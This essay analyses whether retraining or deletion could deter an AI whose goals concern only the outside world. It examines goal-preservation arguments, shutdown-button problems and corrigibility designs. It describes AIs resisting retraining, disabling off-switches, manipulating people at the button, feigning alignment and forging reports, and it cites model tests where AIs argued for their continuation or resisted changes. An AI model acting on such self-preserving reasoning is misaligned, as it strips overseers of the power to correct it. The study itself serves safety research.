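# Retraining as a Threat to an AI That Cares Only About the Outside World

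## Goals about the outside world, retraining and deletion

A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine, dismissal or prison, that someone announces in advance to discourage an act and imposes on an agent that commits it. Companies now let AI systems change computer configurations, submit jobs and pursue long tasks with little supervision. Some lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether sanctions could discourage the systems themselves from misbehaving, alongside whatever legal measures apply to the companies behind them. The two most readily available measures are retraining a system to pursue different goals and deleting it. Whether either could work as a threat depends on the system's goals. The hard case is an AI that has goals for the outside world but does not care at all what happens to itself.

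Saying that an AI wants something need not imply that it feels anything. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on holding AI agents responsible, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat an AI as having a goal when it works towards some state of affairs and adjusts as it meets obstacles. An agent that finds a software tool unavailable and looks for another way to finish the job has a goal in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

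### Final goals and goals about the world

An agent's final goals are things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are things it wants only because they help it achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives filing tax returns as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to fill in the form for its own sake, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with things they care about, and they would no longer have this goal if the tax were abolished.

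The same thing, such as survival, can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people seem to want to go on living at least partly for its own sake. Bostrom warns against assuming that every intelligent agent would, because designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival. Such an agent might still want to stay in operation, but only to achieve its other goals.

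A world-directed goal is a final goal about how things go outside the agent. One example is Bostrom's AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. His example of an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay is less clear. Its goal is world-directed if it wants the sand counted by anyone, but partly about its own activity if it wants to do the counting itself, in which case a rival that finished first would frustrate the goal.

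An AI could have several kinds of goals about itself besides survival. It might want reward, the numerical score that training assigns to its outputs, more than whatever the score was supposed to measure. It might also want to have a certain character. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. None of these goals is about the outside world, and each makes it fairly obvious how someone could punish the AI.

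An AI with a single goal about the outside world is an idealisation. Arbel and colleagues describe the goals of a present-day AI agent as a tangle of generalisations from its training data, the rewards it received, its operator's standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, with many conflicts among them. The idealisation is useful because it rules out the easy answers about what a sanction could take away.

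### Weights, copies and successors

A trained language model consists largely of a list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a thousand copies of the model at once. Each running copy, or instance, starts from the same weights, and none is the original in any sense that affects its behaviour.

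When an AI can be copied, it is hard to say what counts as doing something to "the AI". Arbel and colleagues imagine a household AI assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the house now contains one agent or eighteen. Their answer depends on the copies' goals. If every instance of a model shares one goal, ending a single conversation matters little, because many other instances are still pursuing it. But if each instance has picked up its own goal from its own user, ending the conversation may remove the only agent pursuing that goal.

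Temporary shutdown means stopping the running copies and keeping the weights, so the developer can restart the model later, unchanged. Retirement is the same, but with no set end date. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic had promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

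Deletion is much more drastic, because it means destroying every copy of the weights so that the model can never run again. If a forgotten backup or a stolen copy remains, the model has only been shut down and could be run again.

Retraining means further training that changes a model's weights so that it pursues different goals. Giving the model new written instructions is different because it leaves the weights unchanged. The retrained model may keep much of the old model's knowledge and skill and use them for other purposes. If a developer retrains one copy but keeps the old weights, the old goals are not gone, because the developer could run the old model again at any time. A fair comparison of retraining with deletion therefore has to assume that the developer keeps no earlier version.

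After a model is deleted, its work usually still needs doing, and another system, the successor, takes over. The successor may have much the same goals as the deleted model or entirely different ones, and there is some sign that present models respond to the difference. Anthropic found that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when the replacement did not share its values. We can't tell from this behaviour whether the model cared about its own survival, those values, or both.

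### When a sanction discourages

A sanction discourages an agent only if it makes things worse by that agent's own standards. Exile is a heavy penalty for someone attached to home, but it helps someone who already meant to leave, even if the judge would hate to go.

The condition is easy to put in symbols. Let *b* be how good things will be, by the agent's standards, if it behaves. Let *m* be how good they will be if it misbehaves and gets away with it, and *s* how good they will be if it misbehaves and suffers the sanction. Let *p* be the chance that a misbehaving agent suffers the sanction. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability will behave when

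*b* > *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *m*.

If *m* is lower than *b*, the agent has no temptation and needs no threat. If *m* is higher, the sanction must bring *s* below *b*, and the less likely detection is, the further below *b* it must be. If the agent does not mind the penalty, *s* equals *m*, and even certain detection does not deter it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models such a case. A superintelligent AI with goals that people do not share needs zinc, which it can either trade for or steal. Trading is worth *E* to the AI, while stealing and then suffering the sanction is worth −*P*. If the AI expects the sanction, it trades whenever *E* is greater than −*P*. The threat must also be credible, which means that punishing the AI must be less bad for people than the harm they would otherwise put up with. In this model, even a misaligned AI will respect property if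 both conditions hold.

However, the model depends on the assumption that people can do something to the AI that it would count as a real loss, *P*. That assumption may not hold for an AI that cares only about the outside world.

Arbel and colleagues add two practical requirements. The AI has to learn of the sanction, and the sanction has to fall on the right agent. They illustrate the second with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. Betty does not care about Anna, so punishing Anna does not deter Betty. An operator could easily make the same mistake with AI systems by shutting down one misbehaving instance while a hundred others pursue the same goal from the same weights. Like punishing Anna, this would not deter the others.

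### An AI that cares only about forests

Suppose a conservation agency runs an AI whose only final goal is for as much forest as possible to grow back, anywhere in the world. The AI studies satellite pictures, chooses land, hires planting crews and applies for grants. It does not care who plants the trees, who gets the credit, or whether it is still running when they mature. It feels no pain and owns nothing, and the money it handles belongs to the agency.

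The AI works out that it could win a larger grant by forging the survival figures for an earlier batch of seedlings. Suppose an honest application would lead to 1,000 hectares of new forest and an undetected forgery to 1,500, counting all later effects. The agency wants to find a sanction it could announce that would deter the AI from forging the figures.

Few of the usual threats apply to an AI that cares only about the outside world. It has no savings to fine and no body to hurt, and prison and disgrace mean nothing to it. Even the threat of ending its existence seems ineffective, since it places no value on existing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, takes a similar view of the AI agents now used in scientific computing. He imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation, which could make the job finish by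 switching off the check that reveals the fault. A human scientist tempted to do this knows that they may suffer for it later. The agent may predict the consequences just as well, but it has no future of its own to protect. Its operators can alter or terminate it, but DeBardeleben counts both as engineering control, not punishment.

One could try to fix this by building an AI that does value its own continuation. DeBardeleben is rightly wary of this idea. An AI with a strong wish to keep running might resist shutdown or hide its defects, so trying to make it punishable could make it harder to control.

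However, the puzzle has a gap. DeBardeleben looks for a personal stake, something that can go badly for the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues require only that a sanction, on balance, interfere with the agent's goal. People often meet one of these tests without the other. For example, someone with no fear for their own safety may give in at once to a threat against their child. The forest AI is defined as having no personal stake, so it fails the first test. Whether it fails the second depends on what retraining or deleting it would do to forests.

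Suppose, in the invented example, that the agency has an even chance of catching a forgery. The threat then works only if the AI expects fewer than 500 hectares after the agency catches the forgery and carries out the sanction, regardless of how the AI feels about its own fate. At exactly 500, forging would bring an expected 1,000 hectares (half of 500 plus half of 1,500), the same as honesty.

### Why compare these two penalties

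Developers can already retrain or delete their AI systems, and they routinely retrain them. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), point out that the law treats an AI system as its owner's property, which the owner may modify or destroy at will. They also explain that owners would want to do so because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by eighty per cent.

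Developers usually retrain an AI for reasons other than punishment. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three reasons for changing an AI's goal: the developer specified the wrong one, the AI learned the wrong one from its training examples, or the developer's preferences have changed. Hudson wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning their goals give them no reason to avoid correction or shutdown through proper channels. The forest AI's goals lack this feature. Retraining it is a sanction only if the agency announces beforehand that it will retrain the AI for forgery.

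Developers already act when models misbehave. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI changed the training of a model that had pursued misaligned actions, then put it back into use. OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. A developer that withholds a model like this can store, retrain or destroy its weights.

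Strictly speaking, deleting a model goes further than taking it out of service, and Anthropic has promised not to delete models it has publicly released or put to significant internal use. The promise does not bind other developers. The essay *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break the promise if a model is dangerous enough, because even keeping it in storage may be too risky when outsiders could steal the weights or the AI could smuggle them out. This safety reason for deletion would hold even if no AI ever heard of it. A developer who deletes models for this reason might still wonder whether announcing the policy would have any deterrent effect.

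Retraining and deletion both stop an AI from achieving its goal, but they leave different things behind. Salib and Goldstein, who argue that AIs have nothing to lose under present law, class shutdown, retraining and total control together as attacks for this reason. Hudson goes further, comparing shutdown to giving an agent the new goal of shutting down at once, and a change of goal to shutting the agent down and putting a different one in its place. But the conservation agency has to announce one or the other. Retraining leaves a capable system with some other aim, perhaps one that still has a great deal of knowledge about land and grants. If the agency deletes the system instead, what happens to the forests depends on the successor.

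## Why an agent that cares only about the world has reason to keep its goals

The forest AI does not care what happens to itself, but it may still have a reason to avoid retraining, because retraining would make a capable forest planner work on something else. Bostrom calls keeping one's final goals unchanged *goal-content integrity* and counts it among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue.

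### The argument in steps

1. The agent ranks its options by how well it expects each one to serve its present final goal.
2. The agent's own future conduct will affect how well things go by that goal.
3. If its final goal changes, the agent will act on the new goal instead.
4. Acting on the new goal will serve the present goal less well than acting on the present goal would.
5. So the agent expects things to go worse, by its present goal, if the change happens.
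6. So the agent has a reason to prevent the change, and preventing it is worth up to the difference.

The first four lines are premises and the last two are conclusions. Writers often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the argument needs it because an agent would sometimes act the same way under two different goals.

An inequality makes this more exact. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is by some standard. Let *U* be the agent's present utility function and *V* the one it would have after the change. For the forest AI, *U* could simply be the area of new forest. Write E[*U* | keep] for the average value of *U* that the agent expects if it keeps its goal, and E[*U* | change] for the average it expects if its goal changes. The fifth line then becomes

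E[*U* | keep] > E[*U* | change].

If the agent keeps its goal, it will later choose the course of action with the highest expected *U*. If its goal changes, it will choose the one with the highest expected *V*. The same courses of action are open to it either way, so the second choice can at best tie with the first in expected *U*, and since Premise 4 rules out a tie, the second choice must be worse by that standard.

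This assumes that the change affects only the agent's goal. Hudson notes that an agent might want to accept an update that changed both its goal and its capabilities. For example, the forest AI might welcome retraining that made it care slightly less about forests but become far better at growing them.

Both sides of the inequality use *U*. If we scored the right-hand side by *V*, the change could look harmless or even attractive, since the changed agent might get everything it then wanted. An old joke depends on the same slip. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces it back to at least 1834: someone is glad they don't like spinach, because if they did they would eat it, and they can't bear the stuff. The joke works because the only thing wrong with eating spinach is the dislike, which would be gone.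 By contrast, someone offered a pill that would make them want to murder people has reason to refuse it. Their future self might enjoy the murders, but their present self objects to the murders themselves, which would still happen.

The difference between the two sides, *L* = E[*U* | keep] − E[*U* | change], is the expected loss in *U* if the agent's goals change. If a precaution would certainly prevent the change, the agent should take it whenever the precaution itself lowers expected *U* by less than *L*. If the precaution works only with probability *q*, the agent should accept a reduction of at most *q* × *L*. For the forest AI, this reduction means less forest, because any money or staff time it spends on guarding its goals can't go into planting.

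### No premise about the self

The premises mention the agent only as one of the things that affect how much forest there will be. None of them assigns value to the agent's survival, comfort or character.

Hudson calls a goal *basic* if it places no intrinsic value on which goals the agent has. In Hudson's formal model, this means that the reward for moving from one state of the world to the next does not depend on the agent's goal before or after the move. If two worlds are identical except that the AI still wants forests in only one of them, a basic goal gives them the same score today. The AI nevertheless prefers the world in which it still wants forests, because it expects that world to have more trees later.

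We can check this by changing whose goals are at stake. Suppose the forest AI learns that a charity on another continent is about to retrain its forest-planting AI to manage car parks. The same argument applies to the other AI's future conduct, so the forest AI should count this as a loss too. If the other AI is the better planter, the forest AI should care more about protecting that AI's goals than its own. An agent anxious about its own character would see this very differently.

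### Omohundro and the Gandhi pill

Most later writers know the argument in the form the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) concluded that almost all systems that can improve themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. The paper, published in a conference volume in February 2008, calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

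*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, notes that a system that finds a faster algorithm benefits from it for the rest of its existence. But if it subtly alters its own goals by mistake, it may behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. Omohundro's example of a harmful goal change is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it used to want.

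Omohundro also defended the first premise, that an agent ranks its options by one consistent standard. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending money and never ending up better off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such flaws, because other agents could exploit them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies has little to gain from removing them all. This weakens the case that every advanced AI will fit the premise, but it does not affect an AI that already does.

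A change of goal can count as a loss even if it is less drastic than the arsonist's. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible resists a change that would make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But the robot's goal is partly about its own activity, so the book lover is a better example of an agent with a world-directed goal, as long as it doesn't mind who looks after the books.

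Omohundro also describes agents that would agree to a change of goals. A system losing a war would rather accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones than be completely destroyed. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. Neither case conflicts with the inequality, because "keep" has to stand for whatever would actually happen if the agent refused. If refusing means destruction, the left-hand side may be very low, and a partial change of goals may be better by the agent's present standard.

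*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If someone offered him a pill that he knew would make him want to kill, he would probably refuse it. The paper concludes that most utility functions should be similarly stable, provided that the AI can correctly predict the effects of modifying itself.

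Omohundro meant the argument mainly as a warning, whereas Yudkowsky and colleagues drew some hope from it. If designers could build an AI that really preferred to be friendly, they would not need to add a separate conscience to restrain it, because the AI would want to stay friendly. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so it is reassuring only if designers get the goals right the first time.

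However, the Gandhi example may be persuasive partly because of feelings that the forest AI lacks. Suppose someone guaranteed that Gandhi would never have a chance to kill anyone after taking the pill. Most of us would still expect him to refuse, out of horror at becoming a person who wants to kill. An agent with only world-directed goals would not feel this horror. Once it knew that nobody would die, it would consider only how much good the pill would stop Gandhi from doing.

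### Bostrom's comparison with survival

*The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its present name and stated it more carefully. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to act to promote them in the future if it still has them. This reason applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns more. If the forest AI finds that birch survives better than pine on a certain hillside, it should immediately drop the goal of planting pine there.

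Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent might feel and struggle against. People file tax returns without feeling any such urge, and the forest AI need not dread retraining to have a reason to avoid it. It only has to work out that there would be less forest afterwards. Bostrom repeated the argument in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought it to a much wider audience.

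Survival is useful for most final goals, but Bostrom calls goal-content integrity "in a sense even more fundamental than survival". This may seem backwards to us, he says, because survival is usually one of our own final goals. Software can move to other hardware or copy itself exactly, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Advanced programs might also swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds. It might then make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, and keeping its goals would be a large part of what it means for an agent to survive.

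An agent that cares only about the outside world can therefore accept its own end if something else pursues its goal. The forest AI would let the agency delete it to make room for a better planner that wanted forests just as much. Surviving without wanting forests would be much less useful to it, because even if it ran for a thousand years, it would plant trees only as a by-product of pursuing something else.

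I think "in a sense" is an important qualification, because the same reasoning applies to the agent's own goals. Retraining one of a hundred copies of the forest AI might do forests little harm, since the other copies would still want forests. Strictly speaking, the agent has reason to want there to be capable agents pursuing its goal. Keeping its own goal is one way to ensure this, and often the most dependable. Omohundro suggests that a system with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

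### The 2025 restatement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, restated the argument in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement describes an AI that does not value stable goals for their own sake and wants only to fill the world with titanium cubes. Such an AI should want agents that care about titanium cubes to exist, because they make more cubes likely. The AI is one of these agents, so it will want to remain one. This version makes it especially clear that the AI need not care about itself, because the reasoning starts with agents in general and only then turns to the AI.

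The supplement then describes an AI with a button that switches it from one utility function, *U*₁, to another, *U*₂. The few lines of code that the programmer may think are enough will not be, because until someone presses the button, the AI chooses by *U*₁, and by that standard the future is better if nobody ever presses it. If the AI reads about the button in its own documentation, it will try to keep people away from it, and if it can edit its own code, it will delete the lines that make the switch.

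One proposed repair is to give the AI a combined utility function that equals *U*₁ until somebody presses the button and *U*₂ afterwards. The AI then has no reason to delete the code, but it does have a reason to influence the person at the button. It will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening the user, if it expects to score better under *U*₂, and it will try to prevent this if it expects to score better under *U*₁. The repair fails because of the first premise, that the AI will steer towards the futures ranked highest by whatever function it uses when it chooses.

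According to the supplement, almost all goals give an agent a reason not to let others change them. But developers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals, so we cannot infer from this how many of the AI systems they build will have such a reason. The supplement also says that the argument had long predicted the behaviour of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that resisted a change to its preferences in a 2024 experiment. The behaviour fits the prediction, but a model could also resist for other reasons, such as having learned to dislike being changed or imitating characters who resist.

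### Testing the premises on the forest AI

The forest AI meets the first premise by definition, provided that its goal concerns forests themselves. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro contrasts a chess robot that wants to win games with one that wants to raise its internal count of wins. The second robot could simply change the count. Similarly, an AI that wanted only a high figure in its forest database might not mind retraining if the agency promised to leave a high figure there.

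The first premise is harder to apply to a present-day AI agent, which has a mix of goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the similar argument that AIs will try to preserve themselves, pointing out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. Likewise, an AI that wanted forests but also wanted people to be able to correct it might lose more by fighting retraining than it gained. One could answer this objection by assuming that the AI places no final value on anything like human welfare. That is true of the forest AI, but it would be a bold assumption about a present-day model.

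Premise 2 depends on the AI's circumstances. The forest AI runs whole planting projects, so its future conduct probably makes a large difference. But if a dozen equally good planners were competing for the same grants, about as much forest would grow if the AI stopped applying, because the others would win the money. The AI would then have little reason to mind retraining, even if it still wanted forests as much as ever.

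The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of retraining. The AI also has to foresee what retraining would do, because otherwise it would have no reason to avoid it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function.

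Whether premise 4 holds depends on the new goal. If the agency retrains the AI to clear land for cattle, the AI will use its knowledge of land and grants against forests. If the agency retrains it to schedule delivery vans, it will stop planning for forests but won't work against them. However, a conservation agency would more likely retrain an AI that had committed forgery to want forests and honest accounts. The only loss by the AI's present goal would then be the extra forest that future forgeries might have won, so the AI would have only a weak reason to resist.

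For the forest AI, the argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 4, which determine how large *L* is. Premise 1 is the most doubtful for present-day systems. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last step, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

Even if the argument succeeds, we can't infer from it how the AI will try to avoid retraining. The agency hopes its threat will make the AI report the seedling figures honestly, but the AI could instead forge them more carefully. Hudson lists several things an AI might do to protect its goals, including blocking updates, hiding behaviour that would lead to one, and pretending to be aligned until an opportunity comes. Each of these could protect the forest AI's goal as well as honesty would, and if the agency is easy to fool, hiding the forgery would also bring in the larger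 grant.

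## Agents that have no reason to keep their goals

Bostrom described four situations in which an intelligent agent might change its final goals on purpose. Others may be able to see its goals and treat it differently because of them. Others may also want it to have particular goals. The agent may have a final goal about its own goals. Finally, storing part of its goal may take more resources than that part is worth.

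### Changing a goal to win trust

Suppose a farmer owns 300 hectares and would let the forest AI plant 280 of them, on a lease that nobody can cancel, as long as it leaves the other 20 as open meadow. Once the farmer has signed, an AI that wants only forest will plant the meadow too. The farmer can inspect the AI's goals and predict this, so the farmer refuses to sign and no forest grows there.

Now suppose the AI lets someone retrain it so that it also wants to keep its promises for their own sake, and lets the farmer check the result. The farmer signs, and the AI plants 280 hectares. The AI will lose some forest on other occasions, when it could have gained by breaking its word. If it expects those losses to total 50 hectares, then by the standard of its old goal it still expects to be 230 hectares better off with the change. Bostrom described this kind of agent, one that makes honouring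 its earlier commitments a final goal and lets others verify it.

The exception is fairly narrow. If the farmer could see only what the AI claimed about its goals, the AI would do better to pretend. If a court would enforce the promise, the AI could get the land without changing. But where the exception applies, a threat of retraining can backfire. The conservation agency might announce that it will retrain a forger to care about honest accounts. If funders would trust the retrained AI with much more land, the AI might do better by getting caught forging.

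Other people's wishes can also give an AI a reason to change its goals. A donor who dislikes an AI that wants only forest might give land to one that also cares about birds, and the forest AI would then weigh the extra land against the attention it would divert to birds. Saving memory is a weaker reason. If the AI's goal included a long table ranking tree species that grow nowhere near its projects, it could delete the table and use the memory for planning, at almost no risk to forests.

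In these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, and it prefers to change. An agent with a final goal about its own goals may want the change for its own sake. Bostrom's human example is a person who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not even like children now. They may want to become someone who cares in that way, or they may want a parent's life and accept the new goal as part of it. An AI that has only goals about the outside world has no such wishes.

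### Three ways to judge a change

The argument also fails for an agent that does not compare futures in the way the argument assumes. Everitt and colleagues studied a model in which the agent, at every step, acts on the world and picks the utility function it will use at the next step. It can pick any function, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor *γ* for each step of delay. They measured how well an agent did by its original utility function, whatever function it later adopted.

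The three agents being compared differ in how they score the future. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the conservation agency proposes to retrain the forest AI to schedule delivery vans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forests would score 0.5 if the AI keeps its goal and 0.1 if it does not. The van schedules would score 0.9 on the new goal's own scale if the AI is retrained.

| Agent | What it scores after retraining | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if retrained |
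|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Van schedules, by the new goal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ignorant | Forests, as if it would go on planting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | Forests, knowing it will schedule vans | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to a function that gives every situation a score of 1 is optimal for this agent. Its total is then 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *γ*), which is the highest possible. In their example, a chess-playing agent submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 forever. After that, it gets the maximum score however badly it plays. It might go on to care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down.

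Retraining threatens a hedonistic agent only if the new goal is hard to satisfy. The agency could threaten it with a goal that is impossible to satisfy, but not with a goal like punctual vans, which can be achieved.

The ignorant agent judges outcomes by its current utility function but predicts the future as if it will keep choosing the way it does now. Everitt and colleagues proved that it values two plans equally if they act on the world in the same way now and differ only in how the agent modifies itself. It therefore has no reason to avoid or seek such a change. It may ruin its own goal by accident, and a threat of retraining can't influence it, because it doesn't foresee that retraining would leave forests unplanted.

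Only the realistic agent both judges by its present function and foresees how it will act after the change. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts with the best possible plan by its original function, every later version it turns itself into will also choose the best actions by that function. It would not exploit the chess bug, because an agent with a guaranteed score of 1 would win fewer games. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had to assume that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. That rule would also stop an ignorant agent from modifying itself, because it never expects an improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule and showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

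The proof covers changes that the agent makes to itself, whereas the agency's threat concerns a change that someone else makes. The same scoring applies to both, though, and Everitt and colleagues accept the unwelcome consequence that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. The proof also assumes perfect rationality. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that the ability to self-modify is no longer harmless when the agent is less than perfectly rational, because the agent can lose its goals through its own mistakes even if it has a good reason to keep them.

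### Building a goal that accepts updates

Hudson tries to remove the resistance by redesigning the goal. The problem appears in a small off-switch game. An AI can carry out its task, which is worth *U*\* to it, or unplug the switch first, which reduces that value to *U*\* − *c*, where 0 < *c* < *U*\*. The AI also decides whether to obey a request to stop, and it gets 0 if it stops.

Suppose *U*\* is 100 and *c* is 10, and a person is sure to ask the AI to stop. Doing the task and ignoring the request brings 100, unplugging the switch brings 90, and doing the task while obeying requests brings 0, so the AI does best by ignoring the person. If the designers make requests impossible to ignore, the AI resists by unplugging the switch instead, because 90 is more than 0.

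A myopic agent, which cares only about the outcome of its next step, has much less reason to resist retraining, because retraining changes what it does later. But it also ignores most of what makes an AI useful. For example, a forest AI that counted only the trees standing next week would have little reason to plant any.

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* tries to keep the useful part of foresight without the resistance. It has four steps.

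1. For each action, the designers estimate how much the agent would achieve by its original goal over the long run if it took that action now. They pay the agent this whole estimate immediately and make it care about nothing later. It will choose the same actions as before, but this includes unplugging the switch, since the estimate counts the benefits of staying in control.
2. They let the agent reject any proper update for free. Unplugging the switch is now a waste of 10, because a simple refusal achieves the same thing.
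3. They always pay the estimate for the case in which the agent rejects updates, even if it accepts them. Rejecting an update no longer earns it anything extra.
4. They add a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting.

With a bonus of 1, the game looks like this:

| What the AI does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task, rejects the request | 100 | 100 |
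| Unplugs the switch, rejects requests | 90 | 90 |
| Unplugs the switch, accepts requests | 90 | 91 |
| Does the task, accepts the request | 0 | 101 |

The best choice is now to do the task and stop when asked. The bonus can be tiny because it only has to break a tie.

Hudson proved that this works for every basic goal, so designers could in principle transform the forest AI's goal. Hudson also showed that, until the first update signal, the transformed agent performs as well by its original goal as the untransformed one. This result also requires that the effects of an action not depend on the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal persists. Bostrom's case of trust violates this condition, because the farmer responds to the AI's goals as well as to its actions. Hudson expects such violations mostly to favour the transformed agent, since people will cooperate more readily with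 an AI they can correct.

The transformation makes sabotage unattractive when it would use up resources, but it gives the agent no strict reason to avoid an action that happens to block updates without using any. Designers therefore also have to ensure that disrupting the update channel would take substantial resources.

Under Hudson's formal definition, a goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if, in any chosen set of situations, the goal were guaranteed to survive the proper signals that would otherwise change it. Such an agent acts as if it won't be retrained, so announcing the retraining can't change what it does. Developers who make an AI fully correctable in this sense therefore can't use retraining as a deterrent.

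### What the gridworld experiments found

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks that moved around a grid of squares. In one experiment, the network had to cross two tiles to reach a goal square, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for a legitimate shutdown order and the other for an illegitimate one, and the network could disable either by pressing a button. Hudson wanted it to disable only the illegitimate tile.

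When both tiles were active, the transformed networks accepted the legitimate shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent the order. None of the four other designs did so in more than 10 per cent of runs, including one that earned a large reward for shutting down. Networks that could not refuse an order pressed the button that disabled the legitimate tile in 62.5 per cent of runs, much as the off-switch game predicts. When no legitimate order could arrive, the transformed networks reached the goal every time.

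The other experiment comes closer to a threat of retraining. A network earned a point for every fruit it picked, whether ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update that would make the network pick only ripe fruit. The standard network could reject updates, and supervision barely affected which unripe fruit it picked. On a grid with plenty of fruit, it picked an average of 7.87 unsupervised unripe fruits and 7.82 supervised ones, and it rejected nearly all the updates.

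By contrast, a network that could not reject updates picked 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits and only 0.33 supervised ones, and it gathered fewer ripe fruits. The prospect of an unwanted goal deterred it. The effect was weaker when fruit was scarce. The network then picked 4.28 unsupervised unripe fruits and 0.72 supervised ones, and it was updated in nearly two thirds of trials.

Updates did not deter the transformed network, which accepted one in about 98 per cent of trials on the grid with plenty of fruit. Hudson describes it as picking fruit without regard to supervision, but it picked an average of 1.09 supervised fruit and 0.43 unsupervised unripe ones, which suggests a slight pull towards supervised fruit.

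These are very small networks in artificial worlds, and Hudson leaves testing the method on large language models to later work. The fruit networks also learned by trial and error during training to avoid updates, whereas the conservation agency wants an AI to respond to an announcement the first time it receives one.

### Caring about the request

An agent might accept correction without any such redesign if it cares about what people ask of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* illustrates this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it than disobey. A theory based only on whether the dog likes eating the thing will mispredict the dog's behaviour.

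This example responds to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that a request to stop can change the agent's choice in two ways. The request may be evidence that carrying on is worse than the agent thought, because if people urgently want it to stop, it has probably misjudged something. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, in which case obeying the request and defying it are different outcomes even if everything afterwards is the same.

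The reply concerns shutdown in cases where carrying on would be catastrophic, but it also applies to retraining. How far the reply helps with the forest AI depends on what the AI learns from the request. If the agency says that the AI's planting methods are killing saplings and that it needs retraining to fix this, the AI may agree, because it has learned something about forests. If the agency says that it would like the AI to schedule vans, the AI has no new reason to think retraining would be better for forests, and it cares about respecting the agency's wishes only as a way to get more forest.

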